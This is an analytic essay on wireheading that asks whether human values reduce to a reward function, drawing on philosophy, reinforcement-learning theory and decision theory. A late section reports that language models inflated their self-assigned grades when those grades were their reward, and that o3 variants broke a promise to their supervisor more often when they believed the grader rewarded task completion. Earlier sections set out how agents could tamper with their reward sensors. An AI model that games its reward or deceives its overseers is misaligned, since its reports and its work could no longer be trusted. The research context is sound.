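Counting refusals is not enough to support the third premise, because the reasons for refusing matter. Someone who refuses only because they fear the tank should accept once there is no tank, and someone who refuses only because they want real company should accept once other people can join. But suppose a woman accepts that the device is safe, that nobody needs her and that she would never regret using it, and still says she wants to go on restoring old boats, not just feel as if she had. She has told us what she cares about, and we would need further evidence to show that she was wrong about it.

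### The case for accepting

Some people who understand the question would still choose direct stimulation of their reward system, because they see no reason to think that anything matters except how experiences feel. They think valuing something is just expecting to feel good about it. They would drop an activity if it stopped being rewarding, and they suspect that other people who claim to value the activity itself would do the same.

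Andrés Gómez-Emilsson's essay *Wireheading Done Right* gives the most developed version of this view. He complains that people bring up wireheading to end conversations about pleasure and rarely consider what a good form of it would be. He agrees that the familiar forms are bad. Stimulants and opioids lose their effect with use and leave people feeling worse. He thinks electrodes avoid that problem but may lead people to neglect food, sleep and their children. Even a stimulant high with no after-effects would be dangerous, because it would reinforce whatever the person was doing, and they might repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours.

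His solution uses three kinds of pleasure: the energetic kind that comes with exercise or anticipation, the relaxed kind that comes with a massage or a hug, and the kind that people find in spiritual or philosophical experience. He proposes changing the brain so that enjoying one kind temporarily weakens the response to it and makes the next kind easier to enjoy. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, wake up full of energy and work hard, spend the afternoon in strange and creative states of mind, and relax blissfully at night. They always feel good but never feel compelled to stay in one state.

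The proposal is speculative, and nobody knows how to build such a brain. Gómez-Emilsson is also too confident that electrodes produce endless bliss, given the doubts about B-19. Still, he answers many of the usual objections, since Leona and Link aren't helpless, keep their friends, and go on learning. Plenty of people who would refuse a pleasure button might accept a life like theirs.

Their acceptance would be only weak evidence for the identity claim, however. Gómez-Emilsson wants his wireheads to have an accurate picture of their surroundings, to be free to leave any state of mind, to produce useful knowledge and to make other people happier. He defends several of these features as ways to survive in a competitive economy, a reason that a pure reward-seeker could accept. But most people would also be afraid of losing these features. The more of them a device preserves, the less people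 have to give up to use it, and the less their choice shows about whether they value anything besides reward. A test of the identity claim has to make people choose between reward and something else.

### Can refusers imagine what they are refusing?

Gómez-Emilsson's side also argues that people who refuse have never felt anything like the state they are offered, and this applies to the pleasure button too. They picture a drugged patient in a hospital bed and compare that with a good day at home, so their refusal may be no better informed than a child's refusal to try olives.

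John Stuart Mill suggested settling such disputes by asking people who know both sides. He was sure that few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of an animal's pleasures. For wireheading, we would have to ask people who have lived both with and without strong stimulation. There are very few of them, and they don't agree. B-19 pleaded for more stimulation, the woman with the thalamic electrode wanted to keep the device but also to be kept from using it, and the man in Tübingen asked for somewhat more stimulation than he had but less than he could have had.

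Even if such people all gave the same answer, it would be hard to interpret, because stimulation may itself cause people to prefer it. If a treatment's only effect were to make people glad they had it, everyone who tried it would recommend it, but their recommendations would be worthless as evidence. Strong stimulation of the reward system could partly work this way, since one of the system's main functions is to change what people want. Gómez-Emilsson himself warns that intense pleasure of the energetic kind can "mess up one's preference architecture".

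This reply has limits, because ordinary experiences also change what people want, and nobody dismisses a parent's love for a child because having the child produced it. The refusers' own preferences have causes too, perhaps upbringing or films about drug addicts. If having a cause were enough to discredit a preference, every preference would be discredited. Treated people's recommendations are worthless because they would recommend the treatment whether or not it was any good. A parent, by contrast, can at least say what is lovable about the child, and can be disappointed.

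So one should look for approval that depends on what the stimulation is like. One way would be to switch it off until the craving faded, and then ask people who still remembered the stimulation clearly whether they wanted to go back to it. In Greene's story, the company runs a version of this test when it interrupts its clients every ten years and asks them. Nobody has run such a test with strong reward stimulation in people. The man in Tübingen came closest, with one night at a moderate setting.

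Our inability to imagine such bliss also matters less than it seems. A woman may accept that it would be better than anything she can imagine, and that she would be perfectly content once it began, and still refuse it. She isn't mistaken about the feeling, so she could only be wrong about whether the feeling is all that matters, and a more vivid knowledge of bliss wouldn't obviously settle that question.

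### What acceptance would show

Suppose a man chooses wireheading calmly, after long thought and before any device has stimulated his brain. His choice shows that he values what he expects to gain more than what he expects to lose, but not that reward is all he values. He may want relief from constant pain, or he may have nobody who depends on him. To find out whether he values anything besides reward, one would have to ask whether he would still choose the device if it also harmed a stranger or required him to break a promise. If he said that neither made any difference, his reward function and his values might be the same.

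It still wouldn't follow that the claim was true of anyone else, because people care about different things. But the identity claim is about people in general, so one person who would refuse on reflection, with every fear and misunderstanding removed, is enough to refute it. Its supporters could say instead that it holds for some people, but they would then need something other than reward functions to identify those people, since the people who refuse have reward functions too.

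Even the man who accepts the device may not value reward itself. Suppose it makes him press the button all day without enjoying it, as B-19's may have done. He would have reason to complain if he had wanted to feel wonderful, but not if he had wanted only the reward signal.

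## How a mind trained by reward can refuse reward

A person whose brain was trained by reward can still refuse wireheading, even if it would give her the largest reward on offer, because she has to judge the plan before she has received any reward from it. So we can't conclude from her refusal that brains don't learn from reward, or that she has made a mistake.

### Judging a plan before carrying it out

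A reward function responds only to what happens, so a person choosing between two future evenings has to rate them in some other way. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that people use their value function, a learned forecast of reward that the brain corrects only after the evening has happened. The forecast and the reward mostly agree in familiar situations, but they can differ widely for something the person has never tried.

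Byrnes gives the example of addictive drugs. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would respond strongly to the drug, but their value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some people go further and act in advance so that a drug will stop being rewarding. Someone with a drinking problem may take disulfiram, which makes alcohol cause sickness, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the opioids' effects. Byrnes describes these people as essentially editing their reward function to match their value function. That description fits naltrexone better than disulfiram, which adds a punishment for drinking but leaves the reward function unchanged.

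Suppose someone offers a man such a drug. His value function gives taking it +5 for the pleasure, −8 for losing his family and −6 for becoming an addict, for a total of −9. An ordinary evening at home scores +2, so he stays home. Past rewards helped form these scores, but the drug's own reward played no part in his decision.

Suppose somebody slips the drug into his glass, and it brings a reward of 20. He expected −9, so the error is 29. If he corrects half of each error (a learning rate of 0.5), the drug's score rises by 14.5, to 5.5. The drug now scores higher than the evening at home, so he chooses it next time. If the reward is 20 again, the score rises to 12.75. His family matters as much to his future as before, yet he now does what he would have tried to prevent a day earlier. Only taking the drug could have raised its score, and he had avoided it because its score was low.

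A real drug might well lose the man more reward than it brings him, and a pure reward-seeker would then refuse it too, so this is not yet a counterexample to the identity claim. The example tests the claim only if the 20 is the total reward that follows from taking the drug or using the device, as it might be if the drug were harmless or the device perfect.

In that case −9 is a bad forecast, and a defender of the identity claim can say that the man refused because of an error. Whether this is right depends on the kind of error. If he falsely believed the drug would hurt, he would change his mind when a doctor corrected him. But he may believe the doctor entirely and still score the plan at −9, because the score comes from what he has learned to care about and not from his beliefs about his future reward. Although −9 is wrong as a forecast of return, it may still accurately measure how much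 he cares about his family, and he has no reason to change the score now just because the drug would change it.

### What reward does to a learner

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues more generally that learning from reward does not usually produce agents that pursue reward. He counts an agent as pursuing reward if it reliably prefers, for example, getting the reward of eating pizza without the pizza to getting the pizza without the reward.

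His argument starts from the premise that a reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. When a man goes out for pizza with his friends, the first bite triggers a reward. His brain then strengthens thoughts such as that it would be fun to see his friends, that the shop was nearby, and that he should lift the slice to his mouth. Few of these thoughts were about reward, so he becomes more inclined to seek out friends and pizza. If he had gone to the shop thinking about his reward circuitry, he would become more inclined to seek reward itself. People can think this way, but the learning process doesn't require it.

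Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever processing led the robot to bin the rubbish. If the robot later finds out about the button, that knowledge alone doesn't give it a reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Turner suggests that people usually refuse wireheading for this reason. For example, they have come to care about their dogs and can see that wireheading would make them stop caring.

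Some theorems seem to prove Turner wrong. They show that certain learning methods end up with whatever behaviour brings the most reward, provided the learner tries everything often enough. If cocaine were extremely rewarding and available only on the other side of the world, such a learner would eventually travel there to take it. But a real learner that tried every possible action would soon die, so real learners leave many actions untried and never learn how rewarding they are.

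Another objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly want other things. So selecting for reward doesn't guarantee agents that want it, though many learners could still want it.

Turner limits his thesis mainly to learners that repeat what has worked before, without using a model of the world to plan ahead, and people do plan ahead. He also accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake and that most care about their experiences to some extent. He thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is close enough to reward, then people are reward-seekers by his definition when it comes to pizza, though they might choose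 differently about their children.

Critics add that simple training can produce a system that does pursue reward. For example, if only the left of two levers gives a reward, a basic network with no memory learns to pull the left one. If an engineer then stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one forever, because it learned only an action. But suppose she trains a network that can remember its past rewards, and moves the reward between the levers from time to time during training. After the training stops, this network still switches levers once it has failed a few times, because it has learned to follow the reward.

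People have memories and live in a changing world, so they may resemble the second network more than the first. This weakens Turner's thesis as a claim about all learners. But following a reward from one lever to another is different from rewiring the sensor that records it. A woman who changes jobs when the old one stops satisfying her is following reward in the ordinary way, and she may still refuse an electrode in her brain's reward system.

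### Why learned values might resist replacement

Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop his argument, has suggested that a person's values also tend to preserve themselves. The brain slowly prunes connections it doesn't use, so a circuit will last longer if it leads a person into situations where the brain uses it. Someone's love of gardening, for instance, lasts partly because it keeps taking them into the garden. After years of pruning, most of the surviving circuits will promote their own use.

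Wireheading would bring far more reward than gardening, so the brain would probably not keep the gardening circuits. On Pope's account, circuits that have lasted tend to steer people away from changes that would eliminate them. The account would also explain why childhood shapes values so strongly and why values become harder to change with age, since later values have to compete with established ones.

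The idea is speculative, and simpler explanations account for much of the same behavior. The man who refused the drug did so because he cared about his family, and we don't need to suppose that his love for them also helped to preserve itself. Pope's account would explain more in a case where a person refuses although nothing they care about is at stake. But such a refusal would be poor evidence of the person's values. A phobia also persists by keeping people away from the experiences that would cure it, and most people with a phobia would be glad to lose it.

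### Which agents tamper with their reward

Computer scientists have used idealised agents, whose aims they can write down exactly, to study the difference between seeking reward and seeking other things. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent's senses and the world. The agent can program the box to show it anything. An agent that maximises reward received through its senses will set the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

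It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability that it does, and $\bar r$ the average reward that the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

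$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If ordinary life pays 0.5, for example, it needs to be only about 67 per cent sure.

Ring and Orseau found that agents without a reward signal can tamper too. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result will make the box display that result, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly will make the box show something predictable. Of the four agents they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from pictures it programmed itself. An agent has a reason to tamper when its success depends only on what reaches its senses, whether or not that includes a reward.

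An agent can avoid the temptation if its aims concern the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends agents that apply their standard of success to their model of the world, and Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two designs directly. A reward agent and a utility agent rate an action $a$ as follows:

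$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r \qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $B(s \mid a)$ is how likely the agent thinks action $a$ is to lead to situation $s$, $B(r \mid s)$ is how likely it thinks it is to observe reward $r$ in that situation, and $u(s)$ is how good the situation is by the agent's own standard. The reward $r$ does not appear in the second formula.

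Everitt and Hutter use the example of a chess player that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose that by playing honestly it would win 60 per cent of its games, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It could instead rewire its sensor to register a win while it loses on the board. A reward agent rates this at 1 and rewires the sensor, while a utility agent rates it at −1 and plays chess. Both agents predict the same events and differ only in what they count as success. Everitt and Hutter note that the same difference appears in the debate about Nozick's experience machine, which a reward agent would enter and a utility agent would not.

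People are not born with a finished standard like $u$, so they are more like an agent that has to learn one. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that treats reward as evidence about what is worth wanting. They prove that this agent gives every action the same rating as the reward agent does, and so also tampers, because a rewired sensor would give it overwhelming evidence that all is well. To prevent this, they rule out actions that the agent can expect to shift its opinion about what is good. Looking in the fridge may show a man that he has milk, but deciding to look shouldn't make him more confident that he has. If he tapes a photograph of milk over his eyes, he knows beforehand what he will see, so seeing it is no evidence that he has milk.

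For the same reason, someone who refuses a drug can discount the approval it would produce in her. Hibbard explains in a similar way why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

Tomasik (2014) thinks the difference depends on whether an agent judges an action by the standard it has before acting or the one it will have afterwards. If it uses the later standard, its best option is to rewrite that standard to give everything full marks. This change would be a disaster by the earlier standard, because the agent would stop working towards anything it now wants.

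An agent can judge a change by the standard it had beforehand, even if that standard is a reward function. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes agents that simulate the likely results of each plan and score them with their present reward function, which removes the incentive to change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that some of these agents take into account that their future selves could act on a different reward function. Those agents have a reason to protect their present one. People plan in a similar way when they avoid a drug for fear of what it would make them want.

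### What this means for the identity claim

These results describe what agents of a given design would do, but they don't establish which design people have. Still, they give defenders of the identity claim a better reply to the wireheading argument. An agent that scores plans with its present reward function has no aims except those the function gives it, yet it refuses to tamper. Perhaps people also value what their present reward function would reward, such as meals and company, which an electric current doesn't provide. That would justify saying that the function rewards the meal and not the current, even though both trigger the reward signal.

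The reply doesn't apply to Nozick's machine, because the machine gives the inborn reward function the same inputs as real meals and friends would. A man who used his present reward function to judge an imagined life in the machine would rate that life very highly. If he refuses because his friends there wouldn't be real, he is using a standard that refers to the world beyond his senses, as the utility agent does.

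Tomasik sketches such a standard for a parent, who might count her own happiness in full and each child's at half. Suppose entering the machine would raise her happiness from 4 to 10, but her absence would lower each of her two children's happiness from 8 to 1. Her total would fall from 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 to 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, so she would refuse. She would refuse even if the machine would make her believe the children were perfectly happy, because her standard counts their happiness, not her belief about it.

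### Do people maximise reward badly?

Some critics of Turner think people do try to maximise reward but aren't very good at it. When people make an important decision, they imagine a few striking outcomes, notice how good or bad each one seems, and take a rough average. A man considering a pleasure machine may picture his wife crying (−12), his children asking where he has gone (−9) and the bliss itself (+10). The average is about −3.7. He rates an ordinary life at 4, so he refuses. But the grief would be brief and felt by other people, while the bliss would last for the rest of his life. If he had weighted the scenes by the reward each would bring him, the machine would have scored much higher than an ordinary life.

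This is a plausible description of how people decide, and it predicts that people who reason better will choose reward more often. Some thoughtful hedonists fit the prediction, but some highly intelligent people choose something they love over reward when the two conflict. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

The objection that the man maximised reward badly also assumes what it needs to prove, that he was trying to maximise it. One test is to show him that he would get more reward inside the machine. If he was trying to maximise reward, he should welcome the correction, as a man who has miscounted his savings would. If he says he knew all along that he would be happier inside, and he still won't leave his children, then he wasn't basing his decision on how much reward he would get.

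Even a dedicated hedonist has to skip many pleasures now to get the most pleasure over her lifetime, so she must be able to keep to a plan that doesn't feel best at the time. She can use the same ability for goals other than her own pleasure, such as helping to build a cathedral she won't live to see finished.

### Does refusing pay off later?

Another objection is that refusing the electrode may bring more reward in the long run. A person under constant stimulation can't defend themselves, earn a living or notice a fire, so a shrewd reward-seeker might stay away from it.

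Ring and Orseau's work suggests that a reward-seeker would respond to such dangers by guarding its own code while keeping the delusion box set to full reward. They also considered a world that can alter or delete an agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best strategy for the reward agent in that world is exactly the same as for an agent that wants only to survive.

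By analogy, a person who cared only about reward would put off wireheading until it was safe, and might work hard to make it safe. The objection can explain why some people say "not yet", but not why someone would still refuse if a reliable guardian were to look after them and the device for the rest of their life. It also seems wrong about people's reasons, since most of those who recoil from the idea haven't first worked out that a wireheader would be vulnerable.

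### Did evolution supply the aversion?

People may instead have evolved to refuse reward, rather than learned to. A creature can't learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake that kills it, but its species can evolve to avoid that mistake, because creatures that don't make it are more likely to survive and reproduce. People may have evolved to care about what is real because those who were content with pleasant illusions left fewer descendants.

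Tomasik describes more ordinary ways in which evolution could have this effect. Most animals can't fake their own rewards because they don't know how. If a drug is common where they live, natural selection will favour animals that find it less rewarding. Boredom stops animals from exploiting one source of reward until they die of thirst. Electrodes are far too recent for people to have evolved a specific aversion to them, so any evolved aversion would have to come from some broader concern.

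If the objection is right, it counts against the explanation from learning but gives little support to the identity claim. An evolved aversion might work through the reward function, as an inborn fear of heights probably does, so that choosing the electrode would bring a punishment. But a punishment of 5 doesn't cancel a return of 20, and a perfect device could switch the punishment off. Alternatively, the aversion might not involve reward at all. People would then have at least one concern that their reward function did not give them, and even the origin claim would need an exception.

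### Was refusing more rewarding at the moment of choice?

In conversation, people also often defend the identity claim by saying that the man who turned down the drug must have found refusing more rewarding at that moment, or he wouldn't have refused. On this view, he was still following reward, because the thought of the drug made him uneasy and the thought of going home to his family was pleasant.

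The reply is true if "rewarding" means that the thought of refusing scored higher, at +2 against −9. But those scores came from his value function, and his reward function would have given the drug 20. In that sense of "rewarding", the reply describes his learned values overruling his reward function, which the identity claim denies.

"Rewarding" may instead refer to an actual reward signal. Thoughts can trigger such signals, so he may have felt relief worth 3 as he said no. This is an empirical claim about his brain. But the charitable form of the identity claim is about return, and 3 is still much less than 20. To make the relief decisive, a defender has to say that people value whatever is most rewarding at the moment they choose. That would imply that a smoker who lights up after a month without cigarettes values smoking more than stopping, even if he regrets it a minute later, which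 few defenders would want to say.

The defender may also count only the choice itself as a measure of reward. By that measure, even the utilitarian who drowns to save five strangers found drowning more rewarding. No observation could then count against the identity claim. The claim would also no longer be about an inborn reward function, because it would apply equally to a creature without one.

To avoid this, the defender has to name the reward in advance. Suppose she thinks the man refuses the drug for the sake of the relief. Then he should accept the drug if a pill took away that relief. If he takes the pill, feels no relief at refusing, and still refuses, she was wrong about him. She may then propose another hidden reward and a way to test for it. The claim remains testable as long as she is willing to stop adding rewards at some point.

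### Do trained AI systems pursue reward?

If Turner's thesis were true of every learner, AI systems trained with reward should not end up pursuing the reward itself. Recent experiments have begun to test this. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models on tasks that included writing one-sentence summaries, and had the models grade their own work. When the reward was this self-assigned grade, one model soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05. When the reward was based on an outside measure, the quality reached about 0.20.

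The models also overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect on the reward, but by less (about 0.55, compared with 0.92), so linking grades to reward increased the inflation. But this doesn't show that the models were aiming at reward. High grades had brought reward, so training strengthened the habit of giving them, as Turner's account would predict for a model with no concept of reward.

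Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had gone through reward training but no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

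A version from late in the reward training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A habit of finishing tasks can't explain the gap within each version, since its two copies had the same history of reward and differed only in what they had read. More reward training had made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

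The finding comes from a narrow set of mostly coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to establish whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Even so, the finding counts against any claim that training by reward never produces a reward-seeker. Turner himself has said that he overlooked one way this could happen. Language models read a great deal of human writing before their reward training starts, so they may have thoughts about reward early enough for the training to strengthen those thoughts. Children, by contrast, have usually spent years becoming attached to other things before they hear that their brains have a reward system.

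## Building a preference function from a person's choices

Economists and decision theorists usually work out what someone wants by asking which options she would choose over others, without examining her brain. If her answers meet certain consistency conditions, theorists can turn them into a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options she prefers. A utility function can rank outcomes differently from a reward function, though people easily confuse the two because both assign numbers to outcomes. If someone would refuse lifelong stimulation of her reward system, for example, her utility function ranks the stimulation below refusing it, while her reward function ranks it above. Her utility function might describe her values better than her reward function does.

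### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which a preference function exists. Their theory deals with preferences between gambles. They treated the probabilities as objective chances, like those of a fair roulette wheel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

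Write $A \succsim B$ if a person likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ if she is indifferent between them. The expression $pA + (1-p)C$ stands for a gamble that gives her $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. Her preferences must satisfy four axioms:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ (or both) | She can compare any two options, even if she likes them equally. |
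| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | Her preferences don't go round in a circle. |
| Independence | For $0 < p < 1$, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$ | Mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides doesn't change which she prefers. |
| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ | Some gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in between. |

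Bowling and colleagues explain independence with two coins that have the same bias. Both give chocolate for tails, but the first gives an apple for heads and the second gives a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the bias.

Continuity implies that someone who prefers two pounds to one, and one pound to death, would accept a small enough chance of death for the extra pound. This can sound absurd, but people do cross a busy road to save a pound on their shopping, and crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

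Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some function $u$ gives higher numbers to the options she prefers and gives each gamble the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances:

$$u(pA + (1-p)C) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C)$$

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a function that represents the same preferences.

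### Constructing the function

To build the function, we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other outcome, we look for the gamble between the best and the worst that the person finds exactly as good as having that outcome for certain. The utility of that outcome is the gamble's chance of yielding the best one.

This works for complicated gambles too, because independence lets us replace each prize with the best-or-worst gamble she finds equally good. Once every prize is replaced, only the best and worst outcomes are left, and she prefers whichever gamble gives the greater chance of the best.

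Take a woman who ranks ordinary life above lifelong stimulation, and lifelong stimulation above death. An interviewer offers her a choice between certain stimulation and a gamble between ordinary life and death. If the gamble gives her a 50 per cent chance of ordinary life, she takes it. If it gives her only 10 per cent, she takes the stimulation. At 20 per cent she is indifferent, so the utility of stimulation is

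$$u(\text{stimulation}) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

We can now use the function to compare gambles she has never considered. An even chance of ordinary life or stimulation has a utility of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A 70 per cent chance of ordinary life with a 30 per cent chance of death has a utility of 0.7, so she should prefer it, even though it is the only one of the two that could kill her. If this shocks her, she can change one of her earlier answers.

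Now suppose that her brain would produce a reward of 1 on each day of ordinary life, 10 on each day of stimulation, and nothing once she was dead. If either life would last 10,000 days, the two functions look like this:

| Outcome | Utility | Daily reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Lifelong stimulation | 0.2 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total reward ranks stimulation above ordinary life, but her utility function ranks ordinary life higher. Rescaling can't make them agree, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes the order. Discounting can't either, because stimulation gives ten times the reward every day. If the two lives are equally long, its return is ten times as high whatever the discount factor.

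Someone who cared only about expected return would have a very different utility function, with stimulation at 1, ordinary life at 0.1 and death at 0. She would give up an ordinary life for an 11 per cent chance of stimulation, even if the other 89 per cent meant death.

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them in real people. The surveys about experience machines suggest that many people would rank ordinary life first, but they didn't measure how great a risk of death people would accept to avoid the machine.

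### Utility in choice and utility in experience

The woman's 0.2 comes entirely from her choices and doesn't measure how stimulation would feel. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices its decision utility. They call the outcome's pleasure or pain its experienced utility, which is roughly what Bentham meant by "utility".

They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility.

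Economists have traditionally ignored experienced utility because they thought that nobody could measure it and that the choices of rational people would reveal it anyway. Kahneman and his colleagues tested whether choices do reveal it in people with normal memories. In one trial, participants held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Later they chose which trial to repeat. Of the 32 participants, 69 per cent chose the longer one, as did 65 per cent of another 37 people in a repeat of the experiment.

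Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember pain. People seem to judge an unpleasant episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its end, and to neglect how long it lasted. Among the 21 participants whose pain fell clearly in the last half-minute of the longer trial, the average rating dropped from 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 14, and 17 of them chose that trial. If we simplify by assuming the pain stayed at 8.5 for the first minute and then fell evenly, the remembered pain is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. But the total pain, in points times seconds, is 510 for the short trial and about 704 for the long one.

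The participants didn't enjoy the extra half-minute, and they all pulled their hands out as soon as they could. In other experiments, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always chose the short one. So choosing the longer trial seems to be a mistake by people's own standards. An observer who built a utility function from that choice would wrongly conclude that the participants wanted more pain.

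Decision utility and experienced utility also differ when the woman refuses stimulation, but her refusal isn't necessarily a mistake, because she might still refuse after comparing the two lives.

Even if pleasure is reward, experienced utility isn't return either, because Kahneman and his colleagues add up pleasure over time without discounting. A pleasure counts the same whenever it comes. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) finds philosophical problems with both this neutrality about time and the assumption that each period of an experience can be assessed separately. Kahneman and his colleagues offer their total for cases in which someone has already judged, on other grounds, that experience is the right standard, and they don't claim that pleasure is all that matters.

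### When preferences can be written as rewards

A utility function for whole lives doesn't by itself assign a value to each day. Bowling and colleagues worked out when one can divide such a function into rewards for single events. The options in their theory are histories (sequences of events) and gambles between histories.

The four VNM axioms are enough to give every history a utility, so one could define an event's reward as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward might depend on everything that had ever happened to the person. In learning theory, a reward usually depends only on the latest event. To get rewards like that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same event $t$ comes before two histories, $A$ and $B$. In terms of utilities, it requires that

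$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means $t$ followed by $A$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $t$ but not on $A$ or $B$. Putting the same event first may weaken the person's preference between the two histories but can't reverse it.

If preferences satisfy all five axioms, and only then, there is a reward function $r$ for which

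$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every event $t$ and history $h$. Suppose a week in the mountains has a utility of 10 for a man, a week at the seaside has 6, and both begin with the same tedious train journey. If the journey has a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the mountain trip as a whole is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and the seaside trip −1 + 5.4 = 4.4. The gap between them has shrunk from 4 to 3.6, which is 0.9 times as large.

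A liking for variety breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose a woman who walks on Saturday would rather read on Sunday, but if she reads on Saturday she would rather walk on Sunday. The axiom requires her Sunday preference to be the same whatever she did on Saturday. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be captured by any reward of this simple kind, and gives efficient methods for checking whether a particular task is one of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the desire to keep a promise as another example, since whether visiting a friend keeps a promise depends on what the visitor said last week. Putting the relevant history into the description of the event often solves the problem, because "reading after a walk" and "reading after reading" can then have different rewards.

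But even when all five axioms hold, the resulting reward function describes the person's preferences, not the brain's reward signal. If the woman who refuses stimulation satisfies the axioms, the theorem gives her a function that assigns 1 to an ordinary day, 0.2 to a stimulated day and 0 to death. Her brain's reward signal would be 1 on the ordinary day and 10 on the stimulated day. Her brain doesn't have to contain anything that corresponds to the constructed function. Even a pension fund would have such a function if its written rules satisfied the axioms.

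### Choices that no utility function fits

The constructed function might still be a good account of what the person values, but only if her preferences satisfy the axioms, and many people's don't. The French economist Maurice Allais came up with the best-known example in 1953. In one common version, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on which option she chose beforehand:

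| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because the chances of winning are almost the same and D's prize is much bigger. No utility function fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing A over B implies that

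$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.89\,u(\$1\text{m}), \quad \text{so} \quad 0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})$$

while choosing D over C implies that $0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$, which is the opposite. The table shows what has gone wrong. A and B give the same prize for tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. By independence, those tickets shouldn't affect the choice, and without them the two choices are identical.

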